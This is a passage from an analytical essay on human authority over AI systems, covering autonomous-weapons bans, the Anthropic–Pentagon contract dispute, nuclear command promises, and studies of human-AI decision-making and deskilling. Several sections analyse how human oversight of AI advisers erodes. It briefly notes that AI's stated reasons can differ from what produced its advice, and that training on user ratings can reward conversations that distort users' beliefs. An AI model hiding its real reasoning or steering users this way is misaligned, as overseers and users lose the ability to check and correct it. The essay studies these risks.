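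The consequences for a reviewer who turns out to be wrong also matter. An officer who has to defend overruling the system, but not following it, will learn to agree with it, for the same reason as the doctor who fears a malpractice claim. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish also warns that a person with little control over an automated system ends up taking the blame when it fails. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that buckles to protect the rest.

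The supplier's contract is a good place to look for signs that a line has failed in practice. A company may tell councillors that its system needs only one officer instead of three, then disclaim liability for wrong rulings because the officer makes the final decision. The company could not promise to save the other two salaries if the officer really made those decisions.

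## Lethal force: a permanent ban and a ban that lasts until machines are reliable

A 2026 dispute over weapons that choose their own targets also centred on the wording of a supplier's contract. In February Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude to run fully autonomous weapons because it considered current AI too unreliable. In May Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter setting out Catholic teaching) that forbids leaving decisions to kill to machines, however reliable they are. Both positions rule out today's systems, but they would disagree about a system that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

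### The Pope's ban

Leo presented the encyclical at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, and Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah attended. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares the priority Leo gave AI to the priority Pope Francis gave climate change.

In paragraphs 197 to 200, Leo considers the claim that machines might judge more consistently than people. A rule that allows delegation once AI performs better would depend on whether that claim is true, but Leo dismisses it as irrelevant. He bars people from entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems.

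The conclusion that the ban should be permanent needs two premises. The first is that a decision to kill must meet some condition besides turning out well. The second is that no machine can meet that condition, however well it performs. Someone who accepts both can believe everything the engineers claim about accuracy and still oppose letting machines decide to kill.

Fourteen Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) had defended a version of both premises in March, in a court brief supporting Anthropic. They wrote as individuals, not for the Church. They argue that in Catholic teaching on just war, force is legitimate only if a person has judged in the particular case that it is proportionate to the military aim and respects civilian immunity. They hold that such judgments require practical wisdom, not just pattern matching. On this reasoning, using a weapon that selects and attacks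 targets without meaningful human oversight is illegitimate even when it hits only soldiers.

The first premise is harder to apply than it looks. An artillery officer who orders fire on a crossroads at night judges the general risk to civilians without seeing who is there. A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks in an empty stretch of desert for an hour could claim to have made the same kind of judgment. The theologians could reply that the drone keeps selecting targets after the commander sends it out, whereas a shell lands roughly where a person aimed it. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle how specific the human judgment has to be.

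The second premise, like the objection that AI judges only match patterns of syntax, depends on a description of AI that may not stay accurate. The theologians also make a stronger argument, that autonomous weapons shift responsibility from people to machines. Nevins's case for human authority over life and death rests on similar grounds, and no improvement in target recognition would weaken it. But a government could meet part of this concern by holding the commander responsible for whatever the weapon does, as it would with any other weapon.

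The words "otherwise irreversible" seem to extend the ban beyond war. On a natural reading, it would also stop a court from letting software pass a death sentence, or a hospital from letting software withdraw life support. Beyond such cases the boundary is hard to find, because most decisions have some effect that nobody can undo. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, software decided which scans got a second reader, and a patient can die of a tumour that a second reader would have caught. If that counts as an irreversible decision, the ban covers a system that found more cancers. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how direct and how likely the harm must be, which makes the fixed line depend on judgment. The town's housing appeals probably fall outside the ban because the council can reopen a wrong refusal, although a family may already have spent a winter in a hostel.

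The ban applies to decisions, so an army could still use AI to translate intercepted messages, find mines or warn a pilot that a building is a school. It is less clear whether the ban allows software that ranks targets for an officer to approve, since her review may be nominal.

Leo also writes about slowing down and escaping competition (paragraphs 106, 107 and 110). The ban needs some way to do this, because an army that keeps people in charge of every strike may lose to one that does not. The Pope can persuade Catholics to value the rule more, but he has no inspectors, and several of the strongest military powers have few Catholics. The theologians note that the Holy See has also called for a global moratorium on autonomous weapons, which would at least restrain rivals at the same time.

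*Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, published in 2019 by the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, is more permissive. Its signatories accept that AI may reduce loss of life in war and protect civilians. They require "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables, and deny that people can delegate moral responsibility to AI. Review can come after a strike, so an army might let a machine fire without a person's prior approval. Leo's wording does not allow that, because he wants a person to decide on each killing as well as answer for it.

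### Arkin's case for better-behaved robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research the US Army partly funded, has argued for something close to a rule that makes delegation in war depend on how well machines perform. He defines an autonomous weapon as one that can pick out and attack a target without further human intervention once somebody has given it the task.

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* compares robots with actual soldiers. A 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq found that about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or unnecessarily damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured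 or killed an innocent noncombatant.

Arkin gives several reasons why a robot might do better. It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It can operate without fear or anger, carry better sensors than human eyes, and combine information from many sources faster than a person. It might also record what the soldiers beside it do, which could discourage them from committing crimes.

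Stressed people also tend to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers showed the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. But people can also trust a machine too much. In March 2003, the software of an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border as an enemy missile. The operators accepted this, and the battery shot down the jet, killing both crew members.

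The survey is good evidence that soldiers set a low standard, but it does not show that a robot can do better. Arkin's prototype had run only in simulation, and he acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how a machine would reliably tell fighters from civilians or recognise someone who could no longer fight. He expected success "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow, well-defined situations.

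In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they met international standards. He thought there might even be a moral imperative to use them if they came to obey the laws of war better than soldiers. Froomkin and colleagues expect a similar shift from permission to duty in medicine.

Arkin doubted that a permanent ban would work, and pointed out that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. Armies went on using crossbows for centuries. Some later bans have worked better, such as the 1995 treaty against lasers designed to blind people, but few generals probably expected those lasers to decide a war, and armies have much stronger reasons to want autonomous weapons.

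#### What the comparison leaves out

A test that measures robots' conduct per engagement can miss an increase in the number of engagements. Suppose an army's soldiers wrongly harm civilians in ten of every 1,000 engagements and its robots do so in five. If using robots puts so few troops at risk that the army fights 3,000 engagements instead of 1,000, it wrongly harms civilians in 15 engagements instead of ten, even though the robots pass the test. Arkin lists a lower threshold for going to war among the objections to these weapons, and believes there are good answers to all of them.

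In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to the test itself, arguing that it relies on a controversial and essentially consequentialist view, in which the results settle whether an act is right. He admits that the theoretical case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but concludes that it is still strong enough to support a prohibition. So a secular argument can reach a conclusion similar to Leo's, although Sparrow presents its foundations less confidently than Leo presents his.

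Arkin also treats soldiers' reluctance to kill as a failing. He cites wartime interviews with 400 American soldiers, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned that research, but soldiers do sometimes refuse to shoot. A government that wants to fire on a crowd of its own citizens needs troops who will do it, and some governments have fallen because they could not find enough. Robots would end this dependence on willing troops. That is one of the losses Kulveit and colleagues fear, and a count of civilian casualties in battle would not measure it. Arkin mentions that armies may be reluctant to let robots refuse orders. Even if armies agreed, they or their suppliers would decide which orders a robot could refuse.

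### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An executive order of September 2025 gave the US Department of Defense the secondary name Department of War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Department had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department at first raised no security concern about those terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

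That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI services contract.

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Department said it did not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose. The Department objected to a company having any say in the matter. When Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never have a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label the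 company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the day before the deadline. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He offered to help the Department make these systems more reliable, or to help it move to another supplier. He also said Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

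On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred every military contractor from doing business with the company. On 3 March he signed a formal designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

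The government's reasons went beyond risk. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and also complained that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Yet on 4 March, after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording, saying he thought they were "very close".

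#### What a rival accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It said the Department could use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. This clause forbids only what the government's own rules forbid. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater".

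The speed of the replacement shows that one supplier's refusal achieves little when the customer has others. Anthropic nevertheless kept this limit in the same month that it gave up its commitment to pause development. The government penalized Anthropic, which had kept the line, whereas in the earlier model of when a line holds, the penalty falls on whoever crosses it.

#### Two courts and two laws

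Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. A federal judge in California ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a fair hearing and misapplied a law about saboteurs. The Department remained free to buy its AI elsewhere, but it could not use a security label as a punishment.

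The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the other case. It declined in April to suspend the designation and ruled against Anthropic on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the second statute, from 2018, defines risk more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas held that it covers a supplier who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress meant it to cover deceptive acts, not open enforcement of contract terms the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

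The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the case was still open in mid-November. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Neither court had to decide whether an AI system should be allowed to kill.

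Both sides relied on AI's unpredictability. Anthropic cited it as a reason not to trust Claude with lethal force. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, and that she and Katsas suggested this could justify distrusting its supplier. If a model is too opaque for the government to trust its maker, its opacity is also a reason not to let it select targets.

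### When Anthropic's refusal would lapse

Anthropic's contract term was a flat exclusion with no expiry date, but Amodei's reason for it was temporary. If AI became reliable enough and the Department adopted proper safeguards, that reason would no longer apply, and the company could drop the exclusion without contradicting itself. Anthropic offered to help meet the first condition by working on reliability. Leo's reason would still apply however reliable AI became. The Catholic theologians wrote that their own opposition to autonomous weapons was stricter than Anthropic's because it was a matter of principle.

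The surveillance exclusion is closer to a fixed line. In a statement quoted by TechCentral.ie, Amodei based the weapons exclusion on reliability and the surveillance exclusion on fundamental rights. Better AI weakens the case for excluding weapons, but it makes surveillance more of a threat to those rights because a more capable system can assemble a fuller picture of each citizen's life from scattered records. A company can therefore need both a permanent ban and a ban that lasts until AI is reliable in the same contract.

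Amodei did not say how reliable a system would have to be. Someone would have to choose a measure, such as civilian deaths, attacks on friendly troops or obedience to orders, and decide how much better than soldiers the system must be. Anthropic would have a commercial interest in declaring the system reliable enough, and the Department would hold most of the evidence from combat. Errors could also be hard to confirm, because the only people who know who was in a building may die in the air strike. A hospital, by comparison, can check a diagnosis against a later biopsy.

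Anthropic also could not enforce the exclusion. The California court found that it was purely contractual. Anthropic could not shut down or alter a model after delivery, or directly see how the Department used it. This helped the company in court by undercutting the claim that it could sabotage an operation, but it also meant that the Department could have broken the term without Anthropic finding out. The company's influence came from what it trained into the next version, which is why the appeals court majority was not reassured.

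### What governments have promised

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It never banned autonomous weapons, though Arkin described the 2012 version as close to a quasi-moratorium. Senior officials must review certain kinds of autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Others are exempt, including some human-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

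The word "appropriate" makes this a standard, in Kaplow's sense, and the Department judges its own compliance. American diplomats have explained at UN talks that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and need not mean manual control. An officer who approves a target area and a time limit might therefore satisfy the directive, but the theologians would probably want a judgment about each attack. The directive is also a departmental policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite without asking Congress. That matters for a contract that permits all lawful uses, because a weapon that violates the policy this year could be allowed next year without any change in the law.

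The promise on nuclear weapons is shorter and firmer. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them, according to both governments' accounts of the meeting. The promise has no exception for a machine that judges better, so it reads as a fixed line, although it is a political statement and not a treaty. It concerns the decision to use the weapons and does not mention the software that detects an attack, assesses it or recommends a response.

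The understanding of November 2026 is less well documented. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader and vaguer. If Bessent's description is right, the understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons. But "involved" could describe an officer who approves each strike, one who switches the system on in the morning, or one who reads its report afterwards.

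#### What anyone could verify

Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person approved a drone's attack. A software change might also let a drone that needed an operator's consent one day fire by itself the next. Inspectors could ask for tamper-proof records of who authorised each strike and when, but even honest records would show only that somebody pressed a button. An army would also be reluctant to show them to an enemy, because they would reveal how it fights.

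Nuclear command is even more secret, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other inspect the software its leader would use to order a launch. The Lima promise may hold anyway, because each leader has a strong interest in keeping that power and little to gain from handing it to a machine. These incentives are a better reason for confidence than any inspection now available, but they apply much less to drones, because an army gains by delegating thousands of small decisions.

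#### How speed strains the promises

Suppose 40 attack drones will reach a base in two minutes, and an operator needs 30 seconds to judge whether each one is a legitimate target. One operator can judge four in that time, so the base would need 10 operators to judge them all, and 20 if the attackers sent 80. A commander with two operators can let most of the drones through, approve firing on them as a batch, or let the machine choose the targets. Batch approval might still meet the directive's requirement for appropriate judgment.

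A ban on lethal decisions would not stop the base from shooting down drones with nobody aboard. The ban would apply if the same system could also fire at the crews who launched them or at a piloted plane. Arkin treats speed as a reason to delegate, since a machine can weigh more information in the time available. If a person could not decide in time, Leo would treat that as a reason not to attack at all, which a commander under fire might find very hard to accept.

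Anthropic's terms would also have been hard to apply in fast combat. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. If they did, a phone call would be a poor safeguard in a fight that lasts two minutes. The judge in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

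In a nuclear attack, the missiles' flight time limits how long a president has to decide. A missile fired from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. Detecting the launch, confirming it and sending orders use up much of that time. If AI cut the time needed to check a warning from eight minutes to two, a president would have six more minutes to think, unless the military used them to launch sooner. The president would also rely more on the software's assessment, with little chance to check it.

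In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The Lima promise would not require a human in his job, because he assessed the warning and did not decide whether to launch. Even if people kept that job, officers who had spent their careers watching an almost perfect system might be much less willing to contradict it.

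## Keeping authority over advisers that know more

Both kinds of rule usually allow AI to advise. Under the Lima promise, a president may still rely on software to judge whether an attack is real, and a council can let officers consult its appeals system before the system has passed its accuracy test. The person who receives the advice can always reject it, but that right gives her control only if she can tell when the advice is wrong.

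### What the right to overrule is worth

Company boards routinely approve what executives propose, and executives approve what their divisions propose, although each could refuse. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains this with a model in which a principal chooses a project and an adviser can recommend one. The projects look alike and at least one would be very harmful, so a principal who knows nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick at random. She learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the adviser learns this with probability *e*. Her best project is worth *B* to her. The adviser's preferred project is worth a share *α* of that to her, so *α* measures how closely their interests match. If the adviser is an AI system, its "preferred" project is whatever its training leads it to recommend.

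The table compares what the principal gets if she keeps the final say with what she gets if she hands it to the adviser.

| Who is informed | Probability | Principal has the final say | Adviser has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | *E* × *e* | *B* | *αB* |
| Principal only | *E* × (1 − *e*) | *B* | *B* |
| Adviser only | (1 − *E*) × *e* | *αB* | *αB* |
| Neither | (1 − *E*) × (1 − *e*) | 0 | 0 |

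If only the adviser is informed, the principal approves the proposal, because *αB* is better than nothing. If only she is informed, the adviser takes her suggestion for the same reason. The final say changes the outcome only when both are informed, and it is then worth *B* − *αB* to her. With *E* and *e* held fixed, her costs of learning are the same in both columns, so keeping formal authority is worth

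*E* × *e* × (1 − *α*) × *B*

Suppose the adviser is always informed (*e* = 1), *α* is 0.8 and *B* is 100. If the principal is informed half the time, her formal authority is worth 10. If she is informed one time in twenty, it is worth 1. She keeps the right to overrule but can rarely tell when to use it, and in that case she still gets 81 on average out of a possible 100. This resembles relative disempowerment, in which people do well from decisions they no longer control.

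A sensible principal may let this happen. She gets *αeB* on average even when she has learned nothing, so the gain from being informed is (1 − *αe*)*B*. With *α* at 0.8, this gain is 60 when the adviser is informed half the time and only 20 when the adviser is always informed. As advisers improve, people have less reason to study the question for themselves. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal also learns less when she supervises many subordinates or has to decide quickly, and both conditions apply to an officer with 600 drafts to approve.

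The principal's high average depends on *α* staying high. If *α* fell to 0.3 while she was informed one time in twenty, her average would drop from 81 to 33.5. The model assumes that she knows *α*. To know it in practice, she would have to recognise the better options that the adviser had passed over, and she rarely can. She might keep approving proposals without noticing that they had got worse.

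In the model, employees put less effort into finding good projects if they expect their boss to overrule them, which gives a firm a reason to hand over the final say. This part of the model applies poorly to AI because the prospect of being overruled does not reduce software's effort, so a council gives up little by keeping formal authority over it. The council does have to spend money keeping its officers informed enough to use that authority.

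### How people and AI decide together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare unlike tasks. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

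When people outperformed AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than AI alone, by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people sorted bird photographs and spotted fake hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system. On the reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, when *E* is low, the right to overrule is less valuable and people also use it in the wrong cases.

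These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared among the studies from 2022–23, but it has reappeared in newer research. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a test of AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents also did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the loss appears in two largely separate sets of studies. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

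In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reanalysed seven sets of clinical data in which doctors recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI system's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The last two columns of the table below, calculated from the paper's counts, cover only the cases in which the doctor's first answer differed from the AI system's.

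| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final answer | Right doctors who kept their answer | Wrong doctors who accepted the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy: small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
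| Endoscopy: colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy: bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

The combination beat both doctors alone and AI alone in only three of the seven studies, and AI was not more accurate than the doctors in any of those three. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it. Their counts for the knee scans don't fit this well, because the radiologists stuck to their first answers whether they were right or wrong. A simpler explanation is that when a system is usually right, the doctor is wrong in most disagreements, so overruling it helps only if she does so very selectively. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI advice, and the spinal study, which showed the largest gain, had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

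#### Advice that people like to follow

Outside the laboratory, some people seem glad to hand over their judgment. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used privacy-preserving software to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and sent the suggested messages almost word for word. A few later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me".

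Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average, so a company that trains its model on such ratings could make the problem worse. Between late 2024 and late 2025, these conversations also became a larger share of the conversations that users rated. The researchers could not establish why, but different people may have started leaving ratings.

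The low rate of severe cases is reassuring about manipulation, but it is little evidence about whether people keep their authority. Sharma and colleagues do not count deference or lost skill as disempowerment in itself, such as when someone relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars. An officer who approves 598 accurate drafts out of 600 has no false beliefs and may be acting on her own values. Their figures would not include her, even though she now decides few appeals herself.

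### Does advice weaken the skill needed to check it?

In the model, people learn less because they have less to gain from learning. They might also lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. In the three months before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% for the 648 examinations they did without AI.

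This was the first study to suggest that using AI makes doctors worse at detecting disease without it, but it did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors may explain the fall in detection. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also below the rate before AI was introduced and supports this doubt. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something else had changed, such as the workload or the patients.

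A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their first, so they learned little from AI that lasted.

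The Norwegian design is stronger because the researchers planned it in advance and took the software away completely. But it included only 13 doctors, and some of the inexperienced ones did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Most doctors used AI for only about 100 to 300 examinations, which may tell us little about someone who has worked with it for ten years or trained only with it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. It would be unwise to design a policy assuming either that skills fade within months or that they last for a career.

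### Measures for supervising an expert adviser

#### Judging before seeing the advice

An officer who records her ruling before opening the system's draft protects her independent view and lets the council keep measuring how well its officers would do alone. The practice fails if she records the first thing that comes to mind or later defends her ruling out of pride. The knee radiologists kept 84% of their wrong answers after seeing a correct one. None of the seven clinical studies had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show whether judging first improves the final decision.

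It may work better if somebody else settles the disagreements. Suppose each appeal has two possible outcomes, the officers are right on 90% of appeals and the system on 92%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 600 appeals, they disagree on about 98, and both are wrong on about five. If a senior officer reads those 98 files and gets three-quarters of them right, the town issues about 29 wrong rulings, compared with 48 if the system decides every appeal. If she gets only half right, the town issues 54. The arrangement helps only if she is right in more than 56% of the disagreements, which is how often the system is right in them. It also helps less if the system learned from the officers' past rulings and shares their mistakes.

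#### Competing advisers

A council could give applicants their own AI adviser to attack the draft. A person may recognise a flaw in a ruling when an opponent points it out, even if they could not have found it themselves. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) draws on earlier work by Dewatripont and Tirole to explain the trade-off. Advocates present evidence selectively, but competition restrains them because the losing side can appeal.

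Competition protects the officer from an adviser that leaves out an inconvenient option, but it fails when the advisers miss the same things. Two systems that each get 48 of 600 appeals (8%) wrong would both be wrong on only about four if their errors were unrelated, but on all 48 if they ran on the same underlying model. A council that buys from two suppliers therefore needs to find out which model each uses. The officer must also be able to tell the stronger argument from the more persuasive one, so she still needs some knowledge of housing law.

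#### Publishing reasons

Legislatures and courts have long supervised agencies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law for ways to supervise AI. A judge who cannot say whether a safety standard is correct can still check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a justification made up afterwards. In a 1983 case that Caputo cites, the Supreme Court set aside a regulator's decision to drop a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags. The judges could see, without being experts on car crashes, that the regulator had never considered requiring airbags alone.

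Under a similar rule, the council's system would have to list the evidence it used, answer the applicant's main points and name the alternatives it rejected. An officer could spot a missing medical letter without being able to decide the whole case. Publication also lets law centres and journalists look for patterns that no single officer would see. Caputo adds that agencies must usually invite public comments before they make a rule, partly because the people affected know things that officials don't. A tenant may know that the flat the system rated suitable has had no working lift for a year.

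According to Aghion and Tirole, a poorly informed principal can also refuse to approve anything until the adviser has ruled out a project that would harm her, if the adviser can produce evidence that anyone can check. For example, an officer who cannot choose the best home for a wheelchair user can insist on measurements showing that the door is wide enough. This protects the principal from the worst mistakes but does not help her find the best option.

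An AI's stated reasons are a weaker safeguard when they differ from what actually produced its advice. Caputo hopes that research into models' internal workings will eventually provide better guarantees than agencies staffed by people can, but Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, doubt that explanations are reliable enough or can keep up with large numbers of AI agents. The experimental evidence is mixed. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that explained its advice. Campagner and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation can make people defer more, and suggest that systems should instead show how reliable they are in the particular case.

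The analogy with agencies has limits, as Caputo acknowledges. A court reviews a small number of agency decisions, each after months of argument, whereas an AI system could issue thousands of reasoned rulings a day. The Supreme Court has also decided that judges should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of the laws those agencies apply. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, that decision made sense to the extent that judges are well informed about how to read a statute. It would make less sense for judges to take over measuring air pollution.

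#### Keeping the choice of ends

People could leave the analysis to AI and keep the choice of what it should aim for. American law requires something similar of Congress, which must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must say so very clearly if it wants the agency to decide a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might keep some choices for themselves, such as how much risk from AI is too much, or whether armies may use autonomous AI. Councillors, for example, could decide that families with young children come before single applicants, and let the system match applicants to flats. Of all the measures, this one protects human influence over outcomes most directly and requires the least technical knowledge.

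Keeping authority is harder than it sounds because most aims are incomplete. Councillors may never have considered a grandmother who looks after children three days a week, but the system still has to rank her. Over thousands of cases, these choices become the allocation policy. Park argues that an adviser that decides which options to present can also gain real authority, even if a manager signs everything.

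The supplier may have settled some of the priorities already. Park tested GPT, Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before and one from after the training developers use to make models safe and honest. This training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. It also changed which groups the model prioritised when a decision affected several. Park calculates that a system that normally picks an option 99% of the time must move about three times as far from its default behaviour to stop favouring that option as a system that picks it 90% of the time. Better instructions may not be enough to move a system that far.

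Some of this resistance to instructions is useful, since a council should not be able to make its system discriminate against disabled applicants. Park recognises that the same limits prevent both harmful and legitimate changes. Before buying a system, a council can at least test for these limits by changing one priority in its instructions and checking whether the rankings of 50 invented applicants change as they should.

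#### Making decisions reversible

Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who lets the agent act without approval but can stop the project later at a cost. She will step in only when the stakes are high enough to justify that cost. If it costs £5,000 to undo a housing decision, the council will leave alone a mistake that does £2,000 of harm and correct one that does £20,000. This arrangement saves officers from checking every case and limits the damage from the worst errors. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend stricter controls on irreversible actions. For example, an AI agent may draft an email fairly freely but face stricter controls on sending it.

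Reversing a decision requires someone to notice the mistake, so it depends on *E* as much as the right to overrule does. Reversal can also hurt someone else, because by the time the council discovers that it wrongly refused a family a flat, another family may be living there. Even a council that can reverse any single ruling may be unable to stop delegating. It could test this by switching the system off for a fortnight each year and seeing whether officers can cope with the appeals that arrive.

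### Regular periods without AI

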